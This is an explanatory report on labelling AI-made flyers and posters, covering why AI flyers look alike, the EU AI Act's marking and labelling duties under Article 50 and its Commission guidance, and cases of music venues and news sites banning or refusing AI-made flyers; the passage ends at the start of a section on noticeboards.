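# Labelling AI-made flyers, posters and notices: community norms, the EU AI Act and the evidence on labels

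## What it means to label AI-made content

Labelling AI-made content means telling people that someone used artificial intelligence (AI) to make or alter a picture, a text or a recording. Whether to label now comes up for school newsletters and posters in café windows, because a chatbot such as ChatGPT can produce a finished flyer in under a minute. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, has required labels on some AI-made content.

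In November 2026 a parent-teacher association sent families a flyer asking for cookies for a holiday bake sale. Stillman (2026), the mother of a pupil, wrote in *Just Because You Made the Poster With AI* that it had dates and details, a cheerful gingerbread man, some candy canes, and the obvious look of AI. The flyer raises three questions about labelling. The first is who made it. A volunteer presumably typed the request, but a company's software drew the picture, after training on the work of people whom the flyer does not name. The second is whether the picture shows something real. A cartoon gingerbread man misleads nobody, but a realistic photograph of a cake table that never existed might. The third is whether the flyer should say that the volunteer used AI. Stillman did not ask for that. She wrote that she would have used AI herself, and she objected instead to the flyer's blandness.

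### How a short prompt becomes a flyer

In *The problem*, the British blogger John Hartnup (2026) published his whole exchange with ChatGPT about one such poster. He gave it the details of an invented spring fayre (a date, a park, free entry, a tombola, a samba band and a circus skills workshop) and asked for a clean, bright layout without pastel or airbrushed art. He thought the result still looked like the posters he was trying to avoid.

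Two pieces of software usually turn a request into a poster. A language model first rewrites the request as a more detailed prompt. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives an example in its developer documentation. A user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the rewritten prompt adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in "a warm, heartwarming style". An image model then turns the prompt into a picture, including any lettering. In one common design, the model starts from random noise and refines it over many steps, using the text to guide each step, so different starting noise should produce a different picture.

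AI-made flyers often look alike. 404 Media's *We Are Living in a ‘ChatGPT Flyer Pandemic’* describes the usual look as big bright text on a dark background, a box of generic icons in a bulleted list, and scattered arrows and checkmarks. The look predates ChatGPT's new poster templates, which TechRadar's *AI slop has escaped the internet* raises as a possible cause. Hartnup had complained of identical posters in June, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced the templates on 8 September. But the templates may well spread the look further, since by OpenAI's count people make more than 3 billion images a week with its tools.

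A better explanation is that image models fill in what the prompt leaves out with defaults. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four image models a prompt for a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, and all four drew a white couple, although the prompt did not mention race. The benchmark uses scenes in which one of the models had already shown a stereotyped default, so it is better evidence of how defaults behave than of how common they are. Defaults also affect ornament. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), wedding rings and hearts recur across three separate attempts by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 at a picture of marriage.

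Researchers have also looked for causes inside the models. In *Breaking the Lock-in*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) ran each prompt through Stable Diffusion 3, an openly available image model, 100 times with different random starting noise. The model builds a picture in steps, and at every step it holds a set of numbers for each region. In the earliest steps, when the model settles the layout, the average of those numbers across all regions was nearly the same whatever the starting noise. Shrinking this average in the early steps made the layouts more varied, and the pictures still matched the prompts about as well. Later training can also narrow the range of pictures. Developers often tune image models using scores from a second model that stands in for human judges. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement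 Learning*, found that such tuning pushes models towards a few high-scoring styles, often smooth and glossy ones that people would not rate so highly. Outsiders cannot run these tests on ChatGPT's image generator, so for most real flyers both causes are plausible but unproven.

The models can draw more than one kind of poster. *DIMCIM* (2025) separates what a model does by default from what it can do on request. One older model, for example, drew refrigerators in few colours until the prompt named a colour. Similarly, Hartnup's posters stopped resembling one another once he named a style, such as letterpress, Japanese minimal or punk fanzine, though he thought sharp-eyed readers would still recognise them as AI-made. OpenAI's product lead for images, Adele Li, wants the remaining signs to fade too, saying in Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), "I don't want to be able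 to see ChatGPT in the world." People who spot AI posters by eye are mostly spotting the default look, so any rule that relies on them will weaken as organisers learn to ask for other styles.

### A label, a marking or a ban

A rule about AI-made flyers can require a visible label, a machine-readable marking, or no AI at all. People often run the three together.

A label is a notice people can see or hear, such as a line at the foot of the page, an icon or a spoken announcement. Whoever designs or issues the flyer can add one at almost no cost. If the flyer circulates online, the platform can also add one, either by asking uploaders to declare their use of AI or by running a detector on uploads. According to the focus-group script in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people can make false declarations, and detectors miss some AI images and flag some genuine photographs.

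A marking is a sign in the file that software can detect. The company that runs the generator is best placed to add it, because it can do so before the user receives the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. The company uses both because, it concedes, no single solution exists. A volunteer who makes a bake-sale flyer gets these markings automatically and may never learn of them. Parents who see the printed flyer will not learn of them either, because paper carries no metadata and the watermark is invisible.

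A ban rules out AI-made work even if it is labelled. Anyone who controls a stage, a wall or an events calendar can impose one, as a music venue in Charlotte did for its bands' flyers, according to The Charlotte Focal's *Plaza Midwood's The Diamond bans AI-generated flyers for band bookings* (2026). Bans are hard to enforce, and this venue relies on its confidence that it can tell when a flyer is AI-made. Whoever imposes a ban also has to decide which uses of AI it covers, since a band might ask a chatbot for ideas and then draw the flyer by hand, or draw a picture and use AI for the lettering.

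A flyer fresh out of ChatGPT therefore carries a marking, has no label unless somebody adds one, and breaks a ban in either case.

### What disclosure is for

People who want AI use disclosed may be trying to prevent deception about facts, to tell readers how something was made, or to protect the work and credit of human designers. A measure that serves one aim can be useless for another.

Deception is the most urgent worry. Gray (2026), in *AI-generated event flyers are catfishing Houstonians*, reported on flyers for events that may not exist, with advice to check a listing before buying a ticket. A "made with AI" label would not show whether an event is real. The bake sale was real even though its flyer was AI-made. A swindler could advertise an imaginary concert with a hand-drawn poster, and one who did use AI would be unlikely to admit it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes process-based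 labels, which describe how content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it could mislead. "AI-generated" is a process-based label. A harm-based label might read "We could not confirm that this event exists", which somebody could write only after checking the event.

Telling people how a flyer was made has value even when everything on it is true. Some readers want to know how much effort went into an invitation, and some want to decide for themselves what to support. Hartnup, who does not object to AI posters as such, thinks organisers can simply be honest about using AI. Deciding how much detail to give is harder. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) looks at ways to show how much of a news article came from people and how much from AI, because readers may take a bare "AI-generated" label to mean that no human was involved. The same label could mislead readers of a flyer if the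 volunteer wrote every word and used AI only for the gingerbread man.

The third aim concerns livelihoods. Tulsa Flyer (2026), a local news outlet in Oklahoma, described businesses, politicians and even some creative spaces generating advertisements in minutes instead of hiring a designer. Axios mentions an older grievance, that developers trained image generators on real artists' work, usually without consent or payment. Labelling a flyer doesn't pay or name any of these people. It could help them only indirectly, if customers came to avoid labelled flyers. A ban, a paid commission or a credit does more for designers. The radio station KLAW reported that residents of Lawton, Oklahoma, took a festival's artwork for AI until they noticed the local artist's signature.

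Much of the irritation with AI-made posters has nothing to do with labelling. In *Your AI posters are ugly*, Posey (2026) vowed to skip campus events that used them. The main complaint was that the posters are ugly, which a label would not change.

Whether a label succeeds also depends on its aim. If readers see and understand a label but believe the flyer exactly as much as before, the label has fully informed them but done nothing to prevent deception.

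### Laws and community norms

The AI Act assigns its duties by role. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A café that makes its window poster with ChatGPT is a deployer. Broadly, providers are responsible for markings and deployers for labels, because of what each is able to do. The social media platform where the café posts its flyer may be neither a provider nor a deployer. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) discusses separate recommendations for the largest platforms, including that they give users easy tools for labelling their own uploads.

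A community norm is an expectation or house rule about AI-made content that a group upholds without legal force. A group can adopt one quickly. For example, in the forum post *We won't share your AI slop event posters*, Kerr (2026) announced the policy of a Chicago neighbourhood news site. By contrast, the European Parliament and the governments of the member states negotiated the AI Act and defined its terms.

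To enforce a law, a public authority has to establish what happened and show that the case fits the legal definition, whereas anyone who walks past a poster can decide that it breaks a norm, often on suspicion alone. People can therefore enforce norms quickly, but they can also easily make mistakes like the one in Lawton.

Breaking the law can bring an official order or a fine, which the accused can contest, while breaking a norm brings refusals and ridicule. A parody flyer that 404 Media reproduced lists the usual penalties: "I'm not going, I'm not donating, I'm not sharing." There is no appeal against these, but an organiser can often put things right by making a new flyer. Norms also operate outside the European Union, where the Act does not, including in Chicago, Charlotte, Louisville and the England of Hartnup's village fayres. A group can object to a poster merely because its members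 find it lazy, while an authority needs a ground already set out in law.

### Which evidence answers which question

Legal texts and official guidance can establish what the law requires, and of whom. They cannot show whether anyone complies.

News reports of quarrels over flyers show that people reacted and what those involved said. They are a poor guide to how common such reactions are, because flyers that no one minds rarely make the news.

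Some studies observe labelling rules systematically. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), for example, examines the rules that social media platforms publish, including who has to disclose AI use and what the platform does itself. Such studies can show what groups ask for and sometimes what happens afterwards, but they can't easily establish causes. A forum that adopts a labelling rule probably already differed from other forums, so a later change in its members' behaviour may have little to do with the rule.

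Researchers use experiments to test what effect a label has. They randomly assign people to see the same item with or without a label, and attribute any difference beyond chance to the label. The choice of what to measure matters a great deal, because believing a statement, trusting its source, changing one's mind, sharing the item and attending the event are different outcomes. Results from posts on a screen also may not apply to paper on a lamp post.

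User tests measure whether people notice a label and understand it. Surveys record what people say they want, but someone who tells an interviewer that every AI-made flyer should carry a label may still walk past the label without reading it.

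## What the EU AI Act and its guidance require

The European Union's rules on labelling are in Article 50 of the AI Act. Its passage on deep fakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered pictures, sound or video that could pass for real, is only three sentences long. It leaves open whether a cartoon counts as a deep fake, whether the rules apply to volunteers and where on a poster the label should go. Two longer documents address these questions, but neither is law.

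### What binds and what does not

The EU AI Act is legally binding. It dates from June 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For Article 50, it mainly gave providers of older systems more time to comply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain in 155 numbered points how the Commission reads Article 50. The Commission says in point 5 that its reading is not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the article authoritatively. National authorities will probably follow the Guidelines anyway, since the Commission wrote them partly to help those authorities apply the article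 uniformly. The Commission consulted on a draft first, so a summary written before 20 July may be based on different wording and numbering.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary and is the most practical of the documents. It turns Article 50 into working instructions and even specifies the letters a label should contain. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues wrote it as independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office. One half covers marking by providers and the other covers labelling by deployers, and an organisation can sign either or both.

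An organisation that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. The European Commission (2026) and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have assessed the Code as adequate for that purpose, although following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Organisations that do not sign can comply in other ways. They have to explain how, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and they can expect authorities to ask them for more information (point 148 of the Guidelines).

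The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which shares its title with the Code itself, states that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. That is formally correct, but a large company that departs from the Code will have to explain why, so big providers will probably treat it as their working standard. A café can ignore the Code and write "picture made with AI" legibly on its poster.

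### The provider's duty to mark

Two paragraphs of Article 50 have little to do with flyers. Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, and Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion-recognition and biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them.

Article 50(2) matters much more here. It requires the provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text both to mark the output in a machine-readable format and to make it detectable as AI-made. Under point 70 of the Guidelines, a marking that nobody outside the company can read does not satisfy the Act. Many providers are American, but Article 2, reprinted with the July amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is established.

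The marking duty applies whether or not an image looks realistic, so a cartoon gingerbread man needs a marking just as a fake photograph does. The user's reason for wanting the picture does not matter either. In the European Commission's example, a family that puts deep fakes of itself on a Christmas card does not have to label them, but the provider still has to mark the images.

The duty does not apply where the AI only helps with standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unchanged. Correcting spelling, cropping, removing red-eye and adjusting colours are exempt. Summarising a text requires a marking, and so does adding a person to a photograph in a way that changes what it shows (point 92). Very small outputs, such as single words, captions and icon-sized graphics, are also exempt. The duty covers mixed work, so if a volunteer draws half a picture and has an AI system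 generate the rest, the result counts as synthetic content.

The Act demands that marking and detection be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements, so signatories who provide image generators have to use two layers:

- **Signed metadata.** The provider attaches a record to the file stating that the content is AI-generated or AI-altered. It adds a time stamp and a digital signature, so that software can tell whether anyone has tampered with the record. Open standards for this already exist, which makes the record easy to read. It is also easy to lose, because it travels alongside the picture and is not part of it.
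- **An imperceptible watermark.** The provider embeds a pattern in the pixels themselves. People can't see it, and it is hard to separate from the picture, but reading it takes a matching detector.

ChatGPT's pictures already carry one of each, C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark.

Text is harder to mark because plain text copied out of a chatbot can't carry metadata. The Code therefore requires only a watermark for such text, and it exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so the threshold is about 150 English words, which is more than many flyers contain. A volunteer who asks a chatbot for the wording and pastes it into a hand-made layout may well end up with a flyer that has no marking. Providers have started to act on longer texts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text written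 by its model Claude, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

Signatories must offer the public a free detection tool, though small providers may charge heavy users, and must present the results so that ordinary people can understand them. They may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to journalists, researchers, authorities and other verified experts, because those detectors are less reliable.

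There is no common detector for watermarks yet. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make theirs work together, for example by building a shared tool or by adding a readable "signpost" to each file that indicates which detector to use. Until then, someone checking a suspicious poster may have to try one company's tool after another. Google has been working with OpenAI, NVIDIA, Apple and others on SynthID, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), and shared technology should shorten the search.

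Even a perfect marking informs only the people who check for it. Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For markings, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when someone decides to verify a picture and opens the detection tool (point 77).

### Whether a marking survives on paper

Printing removes the metadata, and scanning the flyer later does not restore it, because the scanner creates a new file.

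The watermark is more likely to survive printing, because it is in the picture itself. The Code says markings should withstand ordinary treatment, including compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation and changes of scale. It also lists the "analogue hole", where content leaves digital form and comes back, and gives printing and scanning as the first example. The requirement applies only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. Authorities are also to judge a provider's layers of marking together, so one layer can make up for a weakness in another, but on paper only the watermark remains.

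All of this describes what providers should build, but it doesn't show that printed watermarks remain readable. Bontcheva and colleagues don't report how often watermarks survive or set a pass mark. Until the field has recognised benchmarks, signatories will test their systems against internal ones and report the results.

A watermark is probably harder to detect in a phone photograph of a poster on a lamp post than in a flat scan, because of the angle, shadows, creases and perhaps rain. The Code does not specifically mention such photographs, although it covers several of these distortions separately. Until somebody publishes good test results, failing to find a watermark in such a photograph is weak evidence that a person made the poster. Finding one is much stronger evidence of AI use, provided that the detector seldom raises false alarms.

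### Who has to label

Article 50(4) puts the labelling duties on deployers. In point 12 of the Guidelines, the European Commission explains that a deployer's authority over an AI system means responsibility for the decision to use it and for how it is used, and doesn't require technical control. When an employee makes a poster with AI at work, only the employer is the deployer. The same applies when a freelancer operates the system on a company's behalf and under its control: only the company is the deployer.

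A business that hires an advertising agency and takes no part in deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer (point 14). So a shopkeeper who orders a poster and lets the designer decide whether and how to use AI has no labelling duty under Article 50, though the designer may.

Somebody who only displays or passes on what others have made is not a deployer either. The duty falls on whoever decides to generate content with AI, so it does not apply to a library that pins up a stranger's poster. Point 16 applies this to social media platforms, web hosts and broadcasters, as long as they only disseminate the content. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve labels and markings. The AI Act does not make them liable if they don't, but other laws may. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires the largest platforms to deal with the risks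 of deceptive content, however it was made.

Under point 17, a person who adds a label to somebody else's poster does not become a deployer by doing so. Neighbourhood groups and others who run noticeboards or events calendars can therefore label what they display without taking on the maker's duties under the Act.

The Act also leaves out individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. According to point 19, an activity is professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it, or if it belongs to a trade, business, occupation or freelance work. The Commission's examples of excluded uses include individuals who generate deep fakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Such a picture could reach millions of people without a label and its maker would not have breached Article 50, although data protection law, personality rights or criminal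 law might still apply.

The Guidelines do not make clear how these categories apply to volunteers. The exclusion for personal use covers natural persons, but a parent-teacher association is a body. People who act for a deployer in a professional capacity share its duties, but volunteering at a bake sale is hardly professional work. None of the Commission's examples of personal use involves someone making a poster for a club, so the status of much of the community's printed matter is uncertain.

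The Act can also apply to deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will use the output. Point 13 gives the example of posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet. Read literally, this would cover an American bar that posts a fake photograph of its dance floor on a public page. A European authority seems very unlikely to pursue the bar, and the Act does not cover a poster displayed only on the bar's own wall.

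### When a picture is a deep fake

A deployer has to label an image only if it is a deep fake. To count as one under Article 3(60) of the Act, an image must meet four conditions: it must resemble something; that thing must be "existing"; it must be a person, object, place, entity or event; and the image must falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission explains these conditions in points 113 to 116.

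Resemblance means that the picture is highly similar to its subject, though it need not be identical. The deployer is supposed to judge this by comparing the distinctive features of the two.

The Commission's reading of "existing" is the part of the Guidelines that matters most to anyone who makes posters. The Commission says it is enough for a deep fake to resemble something that exists, can plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. It doesn't have to show a real person or place, such as a known politician or the actual village hall. An invented woman at an invented cake stall therefore qualifies, because both could exist. Only impossible things, such as dragons or elephants driving cars, are excluded.

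There is a decent argument for the Commission's reading. The article is meant to reduce deception, and a photograph of a crowd that never gathered deceives people whether or not the people in it exist. The wording also allows this reading, since an invented cake stall resembles existing cake stalls. But the legislators wrote "existing", and if anything plausible counts, the word excludes little beyond fantasy. A deployer could reasonably challenge the Commission on this point, and the Court of Justice might agree. Until it rules, the cautious course for a business is to assume that a realistic picture of an imaginary scene can be a deep fake.

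The list of subjects excludes very little. "Objects" includes buildings, artworks and consumer goods, "entities" means animals and other living things, and "events" means realistic scenes of almost any kind.

Whether a picture is a deep fake therefore depends mostly on the last part of the test, false appearance. A picture can be inauthentic, meaning it is not what it appears to be, such as a seeming photograph that no camera took. It can also be untruthful, meaning it gets the facts wrong. The deployer has to consider the whole picture, including its message, its setting and what its audience expects. A photorealistic style makes a deep fake more likely but isn't decisive. For instance, an AI-generated prairie behind real actors in a film is not a deep fake, because film audiences expect artificial backdrops.

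Under point 114, the assessment is objective and does not depend on intent, so a café owner who never meant to fool anyone can still have made a deep fake.

For chatbots, the Act's test is what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission rejects this test for deep fakes. Deployers have to consider everyone who is likely to see the picture, including children, older people and people who know little about AI, and it may be enough that the picture would mislead some of them (point 115). This is demanding for a street poster, which anyone may walk past. But deployers need not foresee every onward share, so someone who puts a picture in a staff newsletter can judge it by whether it would mislead the staff.

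Small alterations do not usually create a deep fake. Under point 116, a deployer can correct colours, reduce noise or remove a passer-by from the background, as long as the change hardly affects whether people would see the picture as authentic and truthful. The same edit can matter more in a news photograph than in an advertisement.

The Commission's examples give a sense of where it draws the line:

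| Not a deep fake | Deep fake |
|---|---|
| A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | Two real footballers placed in front of what looks like a stadium |
| Mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement | A celebrity who appears in an advertisement only through AI |
| A cartoon version of a picture of a historical event | A realistic AI avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff |
| A real car against an AI-made background, if the car itself is shown accurately | A product that looks better in the AI picture than in real life, if this can mislead buyers |

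The two examples in the last row will matter most to shops and cafés. AI scenery around a real product is usually fine without a label. An AI picture of the product itself is risky because customers may expect to get what they see. Labelling the picture would satisfy Article 50, but it could still be misleading advertising under consumer law.

Many AI-made flyers fall outside the Act's definition of a deep fake. The usual ChatGPT flyer does not look like a record of anything real, so the Act requires a marking in its file but no visible label.

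### The lighter rule for art and satire

If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer still has to disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. Under the Code, exhibition organisers can put the notice at the entrance, in the leaflet or on the ticket, and film-makers can put it in the credits.

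The word "evidently" limits this considerably. The European Commission wants the categories read strictly and excludes anything whose nature might be unclear to the people who see it (point 122). Content that is recognisably commercial or informative, and nothing else, does not qualify. Some advertisements can count as evidently creative, depending on the case. But if a deep fake is both creative and informative, the informative side takes precedence and the ordinary labelling rule applies.

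This is hard to apply to event posters, which are nearly always both creative and informative. A theatre might advertise a tragedy with an AI-made photograph of a burning palace. The picture is plainly fiction, but the poster also gives the time and place. The Commission's rule refers to the deep fake itself combining the two characters, so the theatre could argue that its picture is purely creative and only the text beside it is informative. The Guidelines do not settle this point. A theatre that wants to be safe can easily put a small "AI" in the corner.

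Anyone who makes a satirical deep fake of a councillor must still respect other people's rights under data protection and intellectual property law.

### When AI-written text needs a label

The second half of Article 50(4) requires a deployer to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission breaks this requirement into its parts in point 131 of its guidance.

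A text is published if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. A website or a notice in the street would normally count, but a company's internal newsletter or a message in a small closed chat group would not.

To inform the public, a text has to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Short texts that convey nothing of substance fall outside.

Matters of public interest are those relevant to society, locally or more widely, that merit public debate or scrutiny. The Commission's list includes politics, public services, health, safety, the environment, consumer protection, and cultural developments if they could be a subject of debate. Its examples include an AI-written summary of a town council's decision and a storm warning on a weather service's social media page. Product descriptions and advertising copy normally don't count, unless they make claims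 about something like health or sustainability. The time and place of a bake sale are facts, but they probably don't merit public debate.

Even a text that meets all these conditions needs no label if a human has properly reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which means at least checking the facts. Running a spellcheck or skimming the text before approving it is not enough. The exception lapses if an AI system changes the substance of the text after the review (point 136).

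Editorial responsibility means that a person or organisation is legally answerable for the publication. The Commission adds that readers should be able to find out who that is and how to reach them. A name and contact details at the foot of a printed notice could do this.

Small organisations can use the exception more easily than its wording suggests. If a residents' association has a chatbot draft a notice about a planning dispute, a member who knows the case can check every statement, and the association can print its name and address on the notice. It then does not have to label the text. Honest organisations will mostly want to do this anyway, and the incentive is sensible because checking protects readers from errors, which a label would not do.

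The exception for reviewed text does not cover pictures. An editor who has carefully examined an AI-made photograph and taken full responsibility for it must still label it if it is a deep fake. The difference makes some sense, because a reviewer can correct a false sentence but cannot make a generated photograph real.

### What the label has to look like

Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, and to be given no later than when a person first encounters the content. It must also meet any accessibility rules that already apply. In point 142 of its guidance, the European Commission explains "clear" as noticeable, accessible and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" as easy to tell apart from its surroundings. A notice does not meet these requirements if people can easily miss it or have to look for it in a menu or the terms of use.

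Each person who walks past a poster has their own first exposure to it, so in practice the label has to be on or right beside the poster for as long as it hangs there. A sentence on the organiser's website is not enough. A QR code is not enough either, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without using a tool or taking any special step (point 117). For the same reason, a deployer can't rely on the provider's invisible marking.

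The Act prescribes no wording or symbol, but the Code requires its signatories to use a specific label. The label's main element is the capital letters "AI", of equal height, unless national language law demands a translation. Signatories can choose the size, colour and typeface as long as the label stays readable. They must place it where people will recognise it at once and nothing covers it, for example in the top right corner of a picture. For text, the label goes near the headline or at the top. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start.

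The Code also comes with a free EU icon in three versions, which anyone may use without crediting the Commission:

| Version | When to use it |
|---|---|
| "AI" with the word "generated" | AI made the whole deep fake or text |
| "AI" with the word "modified" | AI altered part of it |
| "AI" alone | The deployer adds its own wording or an interactive layer with more detail |

The drafters added the words "AI generated" to the icon after user tests in several member states favoured them. If a person wrote a flyer's text and only the picture is AI-made, an icon in the corner might mislead readers into thinking the text is AI-generated too. Under the Code, the label should be embedded in the content it describes, which on such a flyer is the picture.

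Bontcheva and colleagues write that the disclosure is "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content". Its purpose is only to inform people that the content is artificial or that AI altered it. This fits a little oddly with the rest of the scheme, because a picture needs the label only if it could mislead somebody, yet the label does not include a warning that it could. A labelled deep fake can also still be unlawful, for example if it is defamatory or infringes a trademark.

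### Dates, fines and enforcement

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, and that grace period has now ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Deployers had no extension, so their labelling duties have applied in full since August.

Deployers need not label a deep fake they generated before 2 August 2026, though the European Commission encourages labelling where the effort is reasonable. A text is exempt only if the deployer also published it before that date. If a chatbot drafted a text in July and an organisation published it in September, it needs a label unless an exception applies (point 154).

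The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a café with a turnover of €400,000 up to €12,000. Authorities have to keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the offender acted deliberately or cooperated. Signatories who have carried out the Code's measures may get a lower fine.

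Authorities can also order a provider or deployer to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). For a poster without a label, an order to add one seems much more likely than a fine.

The Commission's AI Office supervises the marking of AI output where the same company provides both the underlying general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In most cases, each member state's market surveillance authority supervises labels on posters. Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken Article 50 can complain to that authority, which can also act on its own initiative.

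People in some countries may have had no authority to complain to. On 17 June 2026, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, 9 of the 27 member states had designated both kinds of authority that the Act requires for supervising AI systems, 12 had partly done so, and 6 had designated none. Some of the rest have probably finished since. Despite these gaps, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office and national authorities had begun enforcement on 2 August without delay.

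No authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal case under Article 50 by early December 2026. Little can be inferred about compliance from this, because four months is a short time for an investigation and the deadline for older systems had only just passed. The Commission was also partly occupied with other rules. On 2 December, its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* publicised a new ban on apps that make fake nude images and mentioned an online complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises. A complaint about the poster in a café window would normally have to go to a national authority instead.

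The European Commission reported about 190 signatories to the Code at the end of July and listed 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the half on markings and 219 the half on labels, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the half on markings, so the companies behind many of the best-known generators have committed to the two layers. The signatories on labels include Lufthansa, Bulgari, several advertising agencies and news sites, and a few public bodies such as the provincial council of Barcelona.

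Signatories promise to follow the Code. The numbers show who finds it worth signing, but not how well signatories keep that promise. An agency that produces thousands of images a year benefits from an established way to prove compliance. The organiser of a village fayre gains almost nothing from signing and may have no duty to label.

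## Reported cases of AI-made flyers and how communities responded

Even organisers with no legal duty to label a flyer depend on customers and on the people who run venues and noticeboards, some of whom have begun to object to AI. In almost every reported case, the objectors want a flyer made without AI, and hardly any ask for a label.

Some communities ban AI-made flyers, which makes a human-made flyer a condition of taking part. Others refuse to share or display them, which only withdraws publicity. People complain about the flyers where nobody has made a rule.

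| Response | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ban | Thee Stork Club, Oakland (probably 2025); the Thomas House, Dublin (by June 2026); Gus' Pub, Halifax, Canada (summer 2026); UK Games Expo, Birmingham (September 2026); The Diamond, Charlotte (November 2026) |
| Refusal to share or display | Two pubs in Newcastle, England (date unclear); McKinley Park News, Chicago (September 2026) |
| Disapproval without a rule | Oakland First Fridays (spring 2025); Fingal County Council, Ireland (spring 2025); University of Louisville (autumn 2026); Limerick City and County Council (October 2026) |
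| Request for a label | No clear case; Dublin City Council (2025) comes closest |

### Music venues that ban AI-made flyers

Most of the bans come from small music venues, where gig posters cover the walls and the staff often play in bands or make art.

At Thee Stork Club in Oakland, California, Billy Joe Agan noticed that some promoters' posters had odd hands and teeth, and backgrounds with the same texture as the characters, and he banned AI from the club's publicity. According to CBS News' *Oakland bar partners with artists nationwide to take a stand*, he also arranged for artists around the country to draw posters for $50 each, and he estimates that more than 100 have joined. The ban probably dates from 2025, since the press page of Cafe du Nord, a venue across the bay, lists a San Francisco Standard story from 11 September that year about a music venue that banned AI flyer art.

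The Thomas House, a punk pub in Dublin, put up a sign that read, "So for the future (literally), we're not accepting AI flyers for the Pub." On the sign, which Barton (2026) reproduced in *Only Hands*, the pub also pointed out that Ireland's largest art college is next door. The food writer Fagan recounted that the staff had started seeing people with six fingers on flyers. They sympathised with bands that had no money but thought AI was too harmful to the environment to be the answer.

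Gus' Pub in Halifax, Nova Scotia, replaces any AI-made poster an act submits with a plain "No Name" template that parodies a supermarket brand, according to Global News' *‘Keep human culture alive’*. A band that ignores the rule against AI posters can therefore still play, but it loses control of its poster.

The Diamond, a restaurant in Charlotte, North Carolina, that books bands, is stricter. It announced on Instagram that from Sunday 22 November it would not accept AI flyers and that anyone who booked "must have a REAL flyer made by a REAL human", adding, "We can tell." WSOC-TV's *Plaza Midwood restaurant bans AI flyers* (2026) reported that people shared the post hundreds of times. Local reporters covered the ban within two days of its start, before it could have had much effect on bookings.

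Some of the people who made these decisions had used AI themselves. Celine Lee, who co-owns Hernando's Hide-A-Way in Memphis, at first liked that it was free and fast, but changed her mind when she saw a finished poster that looked somehow off, according to the Daily Memphian's *Why is Hernando’s Hide-A-Way taking a stand against AI art?* (2026).

The written rules are very short, and neither the Thomas House nor The Diamond defined an AI flyer. A band that drew its own picture and used ChatGPT to arrange the lettering could not tell from either text whether its flyer would be allowed. Longer policies may follow. Barton, who works for the American arts organisation ArtsWave, was asked to help another arts organisation write a ban on AI flyers for events at its building, and sees more such requests.

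### Noticeboards and calendars

A venue can set rules for the acts it books, but people who run noticeboards or events calendars receive finished flyers from strangers and can only accept or reject them.

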